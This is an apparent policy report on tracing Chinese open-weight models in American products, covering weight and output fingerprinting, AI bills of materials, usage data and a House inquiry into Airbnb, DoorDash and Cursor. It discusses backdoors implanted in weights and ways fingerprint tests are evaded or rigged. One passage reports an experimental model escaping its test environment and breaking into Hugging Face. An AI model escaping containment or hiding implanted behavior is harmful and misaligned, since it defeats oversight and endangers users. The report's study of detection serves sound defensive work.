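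A publisher who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat the basic test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, which takes almost no compute and leaves the model's answers unchanged. Changing the architecture also defeats it. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a more robust version, which matches up the two models' units by their activity before comparing the models. On 141 unrelated pairs, its scores were spread about evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. They were close to zero for every related pair, including some in which the researchers had retrained whole layers from scratch. Unlike the basic test, however, the robust version has no mathematical guarantee on its false-positive rate, which is known only from experiments.

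Developers sometimes change a model's architecture for ordinary engineering reasons. *FNF* (2026) gives the example of solar-10.7b, whose developers started with Mistral-7B's weights and expanded the model from 32 layers to 48. Most fingerprinting methods cannot handle such a case because they are designed for models with the same structure, but methods that match parts of models can. Zhu and colleagues identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta used to make the layers of the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025) reports overwhelming evidence that Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B inherited weights from Qwen1.5-1.8B. Models of different sizes in the same family can therefore share weights. Tags may not record this because publishers often list each size as its own base model, in which case Laufer and colleagues treat the sizes as separate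 families.

Models in the same family can be similar without sharing weights. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, compared more than 110 pairs of models in three groups: models trained independently, models of different sizes from the same series, and models made from a common base. For each layer they computed the square root of the sum of the squared weights, then measured how closely the pattern across layers matched in the two models. Pairs with a common base scored highest, followed by pairs from the same series and then independent pairs. Older methods also recognized a common base but often confused the other two groups, and one did worse than chance.

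In the middle group, two Qwen models of different sizes may score as similar because Alibaba trained both with the same recipe, even if neither contains the other's weights. A score in that range suggests who made a model, but it does not show that the model would inherit a behavior implanted in one particular checkpoint.

Of the older methods in this comparison, the one in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) came closest. It compares how widely the weights in each attention layer are spread. Weights usually average about zero, so for layers of the same size, this spread differs from the measure used by Chen and colleagues only by a constant factor. The improvement probably comes less from the new measure than from applying it to more parts of the network. It would be good to repeat the result on other models before anyone relies on it in a dispute.

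A match also doesn't establish which model was derived from the other. Two models fine-tuned from a third will match each other, and the score is the same whichever model came first. Release dates help establish the direction, and some methods try to infer it. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) reconstructed a family graph of more than 500 models from their weights. That is a small fraction of the models on Hugging Face, and Horwitz and colleagues note that existing methods often assume a single parent, which leaves models merged from several parents a largely unsolved problem.

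By design, Zhu and colleagues' test does not cover distillation. It counts a student model trained from its own random starting weights as independent of its teacher, however closely the student imitates the teacher's answers.

### Comparing outputs

Many companies offer a model only through an app or a paid interface, so outsiders cannot inspect its weights. They can still compare its outputs with those of other models. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models (2025)* describes a method that sends the same prompts to the suspect model, its supposed parent and a set of control models, then counts how often the suspect's outputs match those of each of the others. Some matches will be coincidence, and the controls indicate how many to expect. The tester concludes that the suspect descends from the supposed parent only if its outputs match that parent's significantly more often than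 they match any control's.

The conclusion is reliable only if the controls are well chosen. If they were all trained on very different data, a model that is similar but unrelated could look like a descendant. Distillation is a particular problem because a test of outputs might link a student model to DeepSeek even if the student contains none of DeepSeek's weights.

The usual accuracy figures understate the problem of false positives when an auditor compares many models. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) uses a benchmark of 149 models and variants, with 200 queries to each model under test. It separately scores how well methods work when at most 5% of unrelated pairs are wrongly flagged. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate pairs are truly related. A test with a 5% false-positive rate that found all 10 would also flag about 50 unrelated pairs, so about five in six of its matches would be wrong.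 The benchmark models have between 1.1 billion and 14 billion parameters, so success on them would be only indirect evidence about much larger models such as DeepSeek-V3.

A determined provider can also interfere with the test itself. *Stemma* (2026) proposes a test that needs the source model's scores for possible next tokens, but only text responses from the suspected derivative. It explicitly assumes that the provider does not try to detect, filter or alter its answers to the test's prompts, which is much less reasonable for a company that has lied about its base model than for one that has not mentioned it.

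The accuser may be the dishonest party instead. *SELF* (2025) examines fingerprints that depend on the inputs the tester chooses. One such method, REEF, produced severe false positives when comparing Llama 2-7B with unrelated models. With another, an attacker raised the similarity of two independent models from 28% to 95% by searching for suitable inputs, without changing either model. A competitor's provenance claim should therefore include the test inputs and code, so that others can repeat the test with their own inputs. Where both sets of weights are public, comparing them directly is better.

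### Rakuten's configuration files

The same standard applies to national and corporate models outside the United States. Homeland Security Newswire linked the Japanese model Rakuten AI 3.0 to DeepSeek V3, and the reported evidence was in the configuration files. These files often reveal a model's origin because developers forget to remove traces of the original model. Ajibode and colleagues reproduce the configuration file of a small chatbot, rockchatbot, which still contains the name of the Microsoft model its developer started from.

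A matching configuration file suggests that two models share weights, but it is weak proof. Anyone can edit the file, and developers sometimes reuse a published layout while training their own weights from scratch. All 21 models that Zhu and colleagues compared had Llama 2's layout, but nine had been trained independently. A match in layout between Rakuten's model and DeepSeek's could therefore mean either that Rakuten started from DeepSeek's weights or that it trained a Japanese model from scratch using DeepSeek's design. Comparing the weights would distinguish the two cases, and a behavior implanted in DeepSeek V3 would carry over only if Rakuten had started from its weights.

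"Contains Chinese components" can thus mean different things. Reusing a model's architecture or the software that runs it transfers no trained behavior. Reusing a trained part, such as an image-processing module, transfers whatever that part's weights contain. Reusing a whole checkpoint transfers everything the model learned, at least until further training changes it.

### An AI bill of materials

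Software developers partly solve the same problem with a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components so that a customer can check whether a newly discovered fault affects them. Package managers such as npm and Maven make the list fairly easy to produce. They fetch the components listed in a file, and the program may not work if that file is wrong, so the list tends to be accurate.

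An AI bill of materials would do the same for models. Ajibode and colleagues describe recent extensions to two standards, SPDX and CycloneDX, that add fields for a model's architecture, its training data and the models it came from. A complete bill would also record licenses. If someone discovered an implanted behavior in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a hospital with these records for its suppliers' products could search them for that checkpoint instead of asking each supplier.

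Ajibode and colleagues point out that the standards currently call for information that model repositories do not reliably contain. Generating the bill of materials automatically from a model's files would help when suppliers forget to record that information, which is probably the more common problem. It would not help much against deception, because the researchers' classifier reads tags and configuration files, and a supplier who wanted to hide a Chinese base model could change both in a few minutes.

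A digital signature would prove which supplier made the declaration and that nobody had altered it since, but not that the declaration was true. It might deter lying by making the supplier easier to hold responsible. To catch a false declaration, an auditor would need access to the weights and a comparison method that still works if the weights have been shuffled or the architecture changed. Customers could require this access in their contracts, even if the supplier never released the weights publicly.

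An accurate and complete bill would list each product's ancestry, so the hospital could identify which products contain weights from a suspect checkpoint. Each of those products would still have to be tested to see whether the behavior had survived the supplier's own training.

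## Records of what is actually run: routed traffic, server scans and surveys

Ancestry records can show that a product contains Qwen's weights, but not how much people use it. The share s in the harm formula counts each deployment in proportion to its use, so estimating s requires usage records. Public usage records come from three kinds of sources, each covering an unusual group of users: services that pass requests on to many models, scans for model servers exposed to the internet, and data on what companies buy.

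### Who uses OpenRouter

OpenRouter is an American service that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one account. It forwards each request to a company that runs the model the developer named, then logs which model answered and how many tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) it processed. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzed records covering more than 100 trillion tokens. Three of its five authors work at OpenRouter and two at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z).

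The service mainly attracts software developers who want to compare models or switch between them easily. Its records don't include someone who uses ChatGPT in a browser or a bank that buys Claude directly from Anthropic. More than half of the usage comes from outside the United States. Prompts in simplified Chinese make up only about 5% of tokens, so Chinese-language users can't explain most of the demand for Chinese models.

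Counting tokens gives the most weight to requests with long inputs. By late 2025 the average request had more than 6,000 tokens of input and about 400 of output, and coding requests often had more than 20,000 tokens of input. A coding agent that rereads the same files at every step adds them to the count each time. A model often used in such agents can therefore have a much larger share of tokens than of users or finished tasks.

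The kind of work also differs by publisher. Aubakirova and colleagues found that role-play and casual chat often made up more than two thirds of DeepSeek's tokens, while programming made up 40% to 60% of Qwen's. These labels are rough because they come from an automatic classifier that OpenRouter ran on about 0.25% of requests, all from users who had agreed to it in return for a discount. But the difference is large enough to affect q, the chance that a trigger is present. A model trained by its publisher to put security holes in code would have had more chances per token to do so in Qwen's traffic than in DeepSeek's.

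### Shares of different totals

The highest early figure for Chinese models on OpenRouter comes from Lambert and Brand, whose data cover only the ten most-used open models in each month and so exclude closed models such as Claude. Within the top ten, the Chinese share of tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August because no Llama model was in the top ten by then, though people may still have been using Llama.

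Aubakirova and colleagues instead give shares of all tokens, including those from closed models. Chinese open models rose from a low of 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, and averaged 13.0% over the year. Open models from other countries averaged 13.7%, and closed models from outside China averaged about 70%.

The two measures are related by a simple product:

Chinese open models' share of all tokens = open models' share of all tokens × Chinese share of open-model tokens

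Open models had about a third of all tokens in late 2025. If Chinese models had 72.7% of that third, they had about 24% of the total. Rogin and Frankel, in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*, put Chinese models at close to 60% of all OpenRouter tokens in the summer of 2026, nearly triple their share in January. Their figures independently imply a similar share, about 20%, in January.

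Leaving out the less popular open models probably raises the measured Chinese share. In Aubakirova and colleagues' data, models from the ten largest open-model publishers processed 33.8 trillion tokens over the year, and models from the five Chinese publishers accounted for 69% of that total. The weekly Chinese share across all open models averaged only about 49%. Part of the gap arises because yearly totals give more weight to the later, busier weeks, when Chinese models were more popular. The rest presumably comes from leaving out smaller publishers outside China.

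National labels can also hide a model's ancestry in this data, as they do on Hugging Face. The ten publishers include TNGTech, a German firm whose models account for 1.13 trillion tokens of traffic. TNGTech makes its models by merging DeepSeek checkpoints, but Aubakirova and colleagues assign models to countries by where they were developed, so its traffic would count as non-Chinese.

### OpenRouter in 2026

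Chinese models' share of all traffic grew quickly in 2026, though the published figures are hard to reconcile. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*, citing data obtained by the broadcaster CNBC, reports that the share was above 30% in every week from 8 February to early July and peaked at 46%, up from an average of 11% the previous year. Exame's *Como a IA barata da China tomou conta das empresas* (2026), a Brazilian article also based on CNBC data, gives about 61% for the middle of the year. Either the share rose by some 15 points within a few weeks or the two figures cover different users.

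The reported figures conflict most for February. Exame reports that Chinese models had between 6% and 13% of companies' tokens that month, well below the 30% that The Decoder reports for all traffic. ITPro's *Open weight models are closing the capability gap with frontier models* cites an analysis by the consultancy Juniper Research in which Chinese models processed 4.12 trillion tokens in February and American models 2.94 trillion, which would give Chinese models 58% of the combined total. Companies may have adopted Chinese models later than hobbyists and individual developers did, which would explain the 6% to 13% range. The 58% figure leaves out models from other countries and may cover only the most popular ones. None of these explanations is certain, and a claim about "OpenRouter share" in early 2026 is hard to interpret unless it specifies the total used to calculate the share.

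By September the figures for companies had caught up. Exame reports that Chinese models handled between 57% and 67% of companies' tokens in the week of 14 September, with the share apparently varying between the United States, Europe and a group of 82 countries in Latin America, Africa and Asia. It also reports that Chinese models had reached at least 55% of business use on both OpenRouter and a similar service run by the web-hosting company Vercel. The Vercel data show that the shift was not limited to OpenRouter's customers, but they have no geographic breakdown.

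According to Uren (2026), the House report found that 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. "Most" could mean any share above half, so Chinese open models received somewhere between 30% and 60% of those requests. Rogin and Frankel's figure is also 60%, but it covers Chinese models worldwide rather than open-weight models in the United States.

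| Source | Period | Whose use | Share of what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | November 2024 to November 2025 | All users | All tokens | Chinese open models 13.0% on average, nearly 30% at most |
| Lambert and Brand | January 2026 | All users | Tokens of the ten most-used open models | Chinese models 72.7% |
| The Decoder | February to early July 2026 | Apparently all users | All traffic | Chinese models 30% to 46% |
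| Rogin and Frankel | Summer 2026 | All users | All tokens | Chinese models close to 60% |
| Uren | August 2026 | Users in the United States | All token requests | Open-weight models 60%, most of them Chinese |
| Exame | Week of 14 September 2026 | Companies in several regions | Those companies' tokens | Chinese models 57% to 67% |

Commentators often treat OpenRouter figures as if they covered all AI use. AI Central's *The Undercut* describes CNBC's 46% as "nearly half of US enterprise AI traffic", although most American companies' use of AI never passes through OpenRouter. *How China Is Winning the Global AI Race* (2026) goes further and calls Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 the most widely used AI in the world because it had topped OpenRouter's ranking for two weeks. The ranking can't support this claim because it excludes everyone who uses ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini directly.

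The Chinese share is also now divided among several models. Early in the period that Aubakirova and colleagues studied, two DeepSeek models had over half of all open-model tokens. By late 2025 no model consistently had more than about a quarter. In July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese and open-weight, and each came from a different publisher (Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai), according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). No Qwen model was among the five, although Qwen leads in downloads.

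A single checkpoint can still become widely used within weeks. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January it had 27.2% of the tokens in Lambert and Brand's top ten. If open models still had a third of all traffic, that was about 9% of all tokens on OpenRouter. An implant in such a checkpoint would have had wide reach before outside testers had spent much time on it. It might also have lost most of that reach within months, as users moved to newer models.

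### Servers left open to the internet

OpenRouter's records don't cover models that people run on their own machines. Some of that use is visible from outside because some owners expose their machines by mistake. Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models locally, by default accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Changing a single setting opens it to the internet, and a scanner can then list the installed models.

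*Silent Brothers* reports on a scan of this kind by the security company SentinelLABS and Censys, a firm that maps internet-connected machines. Over 293 days, they found 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries. Most hosts appeared only briefly, and 36% appeared just once. The 13% that appeared more than 100 times, about 23,000 machines, accounted for nearly 76% of all observations.

Llama was the most common model family, followed by Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2. The order was the same whether the researchers counted observations, hosts or days on which a host was reachable. They found both Llama and Qwen2 on 40,694 hosts, about 23% of the total. The share with Qwen2 must be higher, since other hosts had Qwen2 without Llama.

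These family names are probably the architecture labels that Ollama displays for each model. If so, they describe a model's layout rather than whose weights it contains. Models from other publishers that use Llama's layout would count as Llama. "Qwen2" would include Qwen2.5 and the small R1 models that DeepSeek made from Qwen checkpoints, but not Qwen3, which has its own label. Alibaba's total would then be larger than the Qwen2 count and might exceed Meta's.

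Owners also don't necessarily use every model they install. The average host had three models at the start of the scan and four by the end, and many owners probably keep several to compare. Machines on home and telecom networks had more models installed on average, but were less often running one when the scanner checked. SentinelLABS identifies about 5,000 hosts that were reachable 87% of the time and had an average of 1.8 models running, and this group is more informative about use than the other 170,000 hosts.

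A little over 30% of the hosts were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026), and the United States had the next largest share. Some of Qwen's popularity in the scan may therefore reflect Chinese users choosing a domestic model. Without a breakdown of model families by country, the scan can't show how common Qwen is on American or European machines.

The scan is more useful for showing what form the models take. One 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, was present on 48% of hosts, and 4-bit formats made up 72% of the quantization formats observed. The most relevant survival rate for this population is therefore the one for rounding weights to 4 bits, with or without earlier fine-tuning. Nearly half of the hosts also advertised that their models could call tools, which lets them run code or fetch data through other software. A hidden behavior could do more damage on these hosts than on a machine that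 only produces text.

Exposed hosts are not a random sample of private deployments. Scans for them miss a hospital server behind a firewall or a company that uses professional serving software instead of Ollama, and they overrepresent hobbyists and careless administrators. A newer count suggests that more hosts are now exposed. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) relays a warning from the security firm Cyera about a flaw in how Ollama loads model files. The two teams may have counted differently, so the increase from 175,000 is only a rough indication of growth. The flaw put servers at risk whichever model they ran, so switching from Qwen to Llama would not have helped.

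### Where the 80% claim comes from

The most repeated statistic about startups, that 80% of them build on Chinese models, began as one investor's estimate. In August 2025 The Economist quoted Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, who estimated an 80% chance that entrepreneurs pitching to his firm were using a Chinese open-source model. The number came with no sample size or questionnaire.

The claim became broader as people repeated it. Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory* says Casado was talking about companies in his portfolio, a different group from those that pitch to him, and cites the quote to support the sentence "Most American startups are starting with Chinese models." A later headline, Gradient Flow's *80% of AI Startups Are Built on Chinese Models*, omits the investor and the uncertainty, and replaces "using" with "built on". A startup that runs Claude for its main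 product and Qwen for sorting emails uses a Chinese model, but few people would say it was built on one.

Another version applies the 80% only to startups that already use open models, which is a more plausible but much smaller claim. If, for illustration, 30% of startups used open models and 80% of those used Chinese ones, 24% of all startups would be using Chinese open models. Any realistic figure in place of the 30% would also put the share well below 80%.

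Casado sees many startups, so it is reasonable to conclude from his impression that Chinese models were common among a16z's applicants in mid-2025. His 80% figure does not give a reliable estimate for startups worldwide, because it comes from one firm that mostly meets ambitious software companies. Interconnects also describes him as a vocal advocate of American investment in open models, and a high number helps that case.

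### What companies pay for

Payment data show very different results. Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software, tracks its customers' spending on AI. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 6.1% of the businesses that spent money on AI in July 2026 paid for a model-serving platform, the kind of service that offers open and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January. Anthropic's share of businesses was 43.5% and OpenAI's was 39.7%. Ramp's economist found that the growth of open models had not yet reduced spending on either company.

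This 6.1% is not directly comparable with the 60% of tokens on OpenRouter. Ramp counts businesses, so a firm with one subscription counts as much as a firm that processes billions of tokens a day. Its figures cover payments by companies that use its cards and software, whereas OpenRouter's users have already chosen a service whose main attraction is access to many models. Some of the businesses in the 6.1% will be paying for American open models.

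Price accounts for more of the gap between use and spending. According to The Decoder, OpenRouter's Justin Summerville says that Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less than American ones. If Chinese models process 60% of tokens at those discounts, they account for 13% to 38% of spending, so financial data alone would understate how much they are used. Tokens are the better measure for estimating exposure to an implanted behavior, because a cheap request can trigger it as easily as an expensive one.

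Payment records don't put an upper limit on use either, because a company that downloads Qwen and runs it on its own hardware pays Alibaba nothing, and its server bill doesn't show which model it runs. A representative survey could fill some of this gap by asking a random sample of firms which base models are in the systems they run, and for what share of the work. Ramp's data come from its own customers and Casado's estimate comes from the companies he meets, so neither is a representative survey.

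### How far the records agree

In 2026, more businesses paid for access to open models and Chinese models took a growing share of routed tokens, but the two measures rose at very different rates. The share of businesses paying for model-serving platforms rose by about a third between January and July, while the Chinese share of OpenRouter traffic nearly tripled by the summer. Existing customers sending many more requests could explain much of the difference. The server scan confirms that Qwen is widespread on private machines, but a stable ranking of model families provides little information about growth.

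Estimates of the extent of reliance on Chinese models differ, and no single percentage should stand for it. Even the leading model family varies by data source. Qwen has by far the most downloads, but on OpenRouter it processed only 39% as many tokens as DeepSeek between November 2024 and November 2025. Llama was absent from OpenRouter's monthly top ten while it still ranked first among exposed Ollama hosts. Model size explains much of this pattern, because people tend to run small models on their own machines and pay others to run large ones. Downloads track the broad rise of Chinese models but are a poor guide to which checkpoint is used most.

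The largest gap in the evidence is use on private servers. The House Homeland Security Committee concludes that much of the American use of Chinese models is "hard to track", and Uren relays its warning that router data could "drastically understate" that use. The data do understate the amount of use, but not necessarily the Chinese share of all AI use. OpenRouter misses companies that run Qwen on their own hardware, but it also misses the services that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell directly. If the missing use of closed models is larger than the missing use of Chinese models, the Chinese share is lower than OpenRouter's 60%.

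Cloud companies could measure part of the hidden use. Nolan reports that Moonshot has been negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to let them host Kimi K3 in return for up to 30% of the revenue, and that the parties had not settled how to audit token usage. A deal would give each side a reason to count tokens carefully, but the counts would probably remain private and would cover only the copies that the cloud companies sell access to.

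There may be no central record of models run on laptops and phones. Aubakirova and colleagues caution that small models are the ones people most often run themselves, so their total use could be growing even as their share of OpenRouter traffic falls. Scanners can't detect a properly configured copy of Ollama, and once the model is downloaded, it can run without an internet connection.

Products that don't disclose their base model are a problem for every method. If a supplier sends its customers' requests to Kimi through OpenRouter, OpenRouter's records show the tokens but not the customers. If the supplier fine-tunes Qwen and runs it on its own servers, the use appears nowhere. A survey would miss it too, because a customer who doesn't know which model the product uses would answer that their company uses no Chinese models.

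## What companies building on Chinese models have disclosed

Companies know which models their products run and what they let those models do, so their statements can fill gaps in traffic records and surveys, but few have made detailed ones. The fullest come from an inquiry by two US House committees, which questioned the rental platform Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

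### The House inquiry

The committees chose companies whose use of Chinese models was already public. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, and the chairmen gave this as their main cause for concern, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Anysphere released a coding model, Composer 2, in March 2026 and later disclosed that it was built on Kimi, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, according to Jones's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (2026). The committees wrote to both companies on 29 April and to DoorDash on 31 July, days after DoorDash's co-founder Andy Fang described on X how the company used Kimi.

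Three companies picked this way can't show how common Chinese models are in American business, and the committees call the cases "illustrative, not exhaustive". The method may also discourage disclosure, because a company that never mentions its Chinese models is less likely to receive a letter.

In their letter to Airbnb, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the select committee made eight requests. They asked for the name, version and developer of every Chinese model that Airbnb was using or testing, where each one ran, and how much customer data it had processed each month. They also asked whether anyone had independently audited the weights for backdoors or hidden ways of sending data out and, if not, for any internal discussion of the decision not to audit. Complete public answers would provide much of the input to the harm formula for one company, but not the chance of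 a trigger or the survival rate.

All three companies provided documents and briefed committee staff, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee also lists internal evaluation records, classified briefings and consultations with frontier AI developers among its sources. Some of those developers presumably sell closed models that compete with the Chinese ones.

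The committees' chairmen, Republicans John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, released the 50-page report on 20 November. It is their reading of the evidence, not a bipartisan finding. The letter to Airbnb listed only majority staff as contacts, and the committees' senior Democrats just received copies.

The facts about the companies are more reliable than the chairmen's conclusions because the facts come from the companies' own records and answers, and knowingly making a false statement to a congressional investigation can be a crime. Still, each company decided how to describe and measure its own use. The inquiry's documents and briefings can show which models a company runs, but not whether Alibaba or Moonshot implanted a behavior in one of them. In the report's first 20 or so pages, Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation that any of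 the three companies broke the law.

### Airbnb

Airbnb runs customized versions of Qwen for customer support. One powers an AI assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another, which Airbnb fine-tuned, summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Bot Mutiny took these figures from the report and IANS gives the same ones, so a copying error is unlikely, but both outlets depend on what Airbnb told the committees.

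Together the two systems handle about 330,000 items a day, or 120 million a year. At that volume, even a trigger found in only one in a million items would appear about every three days.

Airbnb's Qwen models run on the servers of a US-based provider, and the company said it had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer. According to IANS, the committees accept that American hosting makes it much less likely that user data will go directly to China. Their April letter listed three dangers, one of which was that a company could send sensitive prompts to servers under Chinese jurisdiction. That danger therefore hardly applies to Airbnb's Qwen systems. However, local hosting would not remove any behavior implanted in the weights, because the weights are the same wherever they run.

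Support conversations can contain names, addresses and booking details. A misleading summary could lead staff to handle a case badly, but a person would usually still decide whether to make any payment. The assistant could do more damage if Airbnb lets it issue refunds or change bookings. Press accounts of the report don't describe the assistant's permissions, and they name only the model family, Qwen, not the checkpoint. An outsider who learned of a fault in one Qwen checkpoint couldn't tell from these accounts whether Airbnb was affected.

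Chesky said Airbnb used Qwen because it is "fast and cheap". According to Uren, Airbnb also told the committees that proprietary models gave it "limited flexibility" compared with the "full flexibility" of open-weight ones. In *Frénésie d'investissements, guerre des puces et rêves de robotique*, a Reuters newsletter from September 2026, Hu reports the company's claim that open models it has trained further can beat frontier models at particular tasks. If so, part of these models' value to Airbnb comes from its own training, which it would have to repeat on a new base model.

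Airbnb also uses non-Chinese models. Hu reports that it was giving more of its engineers access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and that its chief technology officer, Ahmad Al-Dahle, said the company had no preference for one model over another.

### DoorDash

Fang said in his July post that DoorDash sent its most complex tasks to Anthropic's Fable and lower-level ones to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (Huang and Li, *China Weighs Limits on the AI Models American Companies Love*). DoorDash said the combination performed better and cost less than using two Anthropic models.

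The company's answers to the committees showed much wider use of Chinese models. Its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and it had authorized and deployed 25 Chinese model families in a "non-trivial" way. Bot Mutiny and IANS report these numbers.

DoorDash's count of 25 families is weak evidence of heavy reliance because its threshold for "non-trivial" was only $5,000 in computing and serving costs. The company could have spent as little as $125,000 on all of them together, or many millions. DoorDash also seems to define a family narrowly. If the 25 came from about six developers, each developer had about four, so DoorDash probably counts successive generations such as Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 separately.

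DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model it had embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. The IANS article begins with the six-month estimate and mentions the easier cases only later.

Nobody has tested DoorDash's estimate by making the switch. The company also had reasons to understate the time needed, to look less dependent on China, and to overstate it, to argue against a sudden ban. Its answer partly serves both aims, which is mildly reassuring about its honesty but doesn't make the number precise.

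If someone found a backdoor in the embedded model, DoorDash could end its exposure that day by turning the feature off, even if a replacement took six months. Doing without the feature for that long would be a nuisance if it summarized restaurant reviews. If it assigned orders to drivers, turning it off could stop the business, and DoorDash might be tempted to leave the suspect model running.

The chairmen's main historical comparison is to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later funded a $5 billion program to remove. The comparison fits poorly with the estimate because DoorDash has no equipment to remove and says it could switch most uses at once. The chairmen argue more convincingly that models are harder to trace than a radio on a cell tower because they are built into other products without a label. That is a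 real problem for a company that buys AI products from suppliers, but DoorDash knows which models it deployed itself.

DoorDash is also the only one of the three whose safeguards have received much press attention. According to Uren, besides checking file hashes, it treats "model inputs, outputs, and proposed actions as untrusted", permits only secure file formats and relies on overlapping guardrails. These measures address different dangers:

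- Some older file formats can run a program as soon as someone loads the model. Formats such as safetensors hold only the weights, so a malicious file can't take over the computer in this way.
- If a model proposes an action, such as deleting a record, software that treats the proposal as untrusted checks it against a list of permitted actions before carrying it out.
- Overlapping guardrails reduce the chance that one missed check leads to harm.

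The last two measures mostly reduce h, the harm formula's term for the average harm when an implanted behavior appears. They don't remove the behavior, and they work better against actions than against subtle errors. For example, a filter can block a command that contacts an unknown server, but it is much less likely to detect that a summary omits an important complaint or that plausible code contains a security hole.

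Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had paid no Chinese developer, and the committees note that spending is therefore a poor measure of how much companies use Chinese models. On Vercel's platform, for example, Huang and Li report that DeepSeek's share of AI use rose from 1% in April to 23% in June 2026, while its share of spending stayed in the low single digits.

### Anysphere and Composer 2

Anysphere built Composer 2 by training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 further for programming, and made it the flagship model in Cursor. According to Jones, the company said at release that Composer 2 performed comparably to top models from OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost. The committees cite Anysphere's technical report for the link to Kimi, but note that it became public only after an independent developer had identified the base model.

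This is an example of a product whose base model does not show up in usage records or surveys. Before the developer's discovery, a business that banned Chinese models could have unknowingly broken its own rule by using Cursor.

Composer 2's work is also more sensitive than Airbnb's summaries. A coding model reads and changes its users' source code, and coding tools often let the model run commands. The base model therefore has some influence on the software of every company whose programmers use Composer 2. Switching to another base would not undo this influence, because code written by the old model would remain in users' products. If Moonshot had implanted a tendency to write insecure code and it had survived Anysphere's training, each customer would still have to find and repair the affected code after Cursor switched.

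Anysphere told the committees that it "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Considers Dropping Chinese AI Models*. This statement doesn't commit Anysphere to stop using them or set a date, and it doesn't imply that the company had found anything wrong with Kimi.

The company also has a commercial reason to switch. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, completed its purchase of Anysphere in August 2026 in a deal valued at about $60 billion, and Cursor has been involved in training Grok, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Anysphere's plans are weak evidence about what other companies could do, because having a possible replacement in-house makes it much easier to leave Kimi than it would be for a small company with no model of its own.

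### Harvey and Hugging Face

Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers, divides its work among models much as DoorDash does. Its head of applied research, Niko Grupen, told the *Wall Street Journal* that staff typically use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for high-stakes tasks. Huang and Li report that cheaper models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Zhipu have become the usual choice for simpler work.

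Grupen's remark confirms that Harvey's staff use Chinese models. It doesn't establish that Harvey's customers rely on one or that confidential legal documents pass through one. He didn't specify the checkpoint, host or safeguards in the published remarks.

Hugging Face is a more surprising case because the work was sensitive. In July 2026, according to preliminary accounts, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Atlantic Council reports that Hugging Face then ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own infrastructure to help analyze the attack. Running the model locally would have kept records of the break-in away from outside AI providers. The model could still do harm by overlooking evidence, and an investigator would have to check its findings against the original logs to notice.

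DoorDash and Harvey both reserve American closed models for their hardest work. Airbnb similarly makes GPT-6 Astra available to its engineers and uses Qwen to answer customers. Simple tasks usually outnumber difficult ones, so a Chinese model can handle most of a company's requests without being involved in its most important decisions. The model's share of requests would then overstate its share of potential harm. Anysphere is an exception, because it put a Chinese base into its main product, Cursor.

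### The dispute over risk

In their April letter to Airbnb, the chairmen made strong claims about Qwen based on tests of another company's model, DeepSeek R1. They cited a US government evaluation in which R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaking techniques, compared with 8% for similar American models. They also cited a Cisco test in which R1 blocked none of the harmful prompts. They argued that Qwen brings "identical structural vulnerabilities" to Airbnb because Alibaba is subject to the same Chinese rules on political content as DeepSeek.

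This inference is weak. Alibaba and DeepSeek trained their models separately, and a shared duty to censor political topics gives little reason to expect the models to comply with malicious requests at the same rate. Poor resistance to jailbreaks is also a fault that anyone can test for, and it is not evidence of a hidden one.

The letter's argument about Chinese law is more relevant to implanted behaviors. A 2017 law requires Chinese companies to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work", which gives Beijing a way to pressure a publisher. The law isn't evidence that Beijing has ever ordered an implant.

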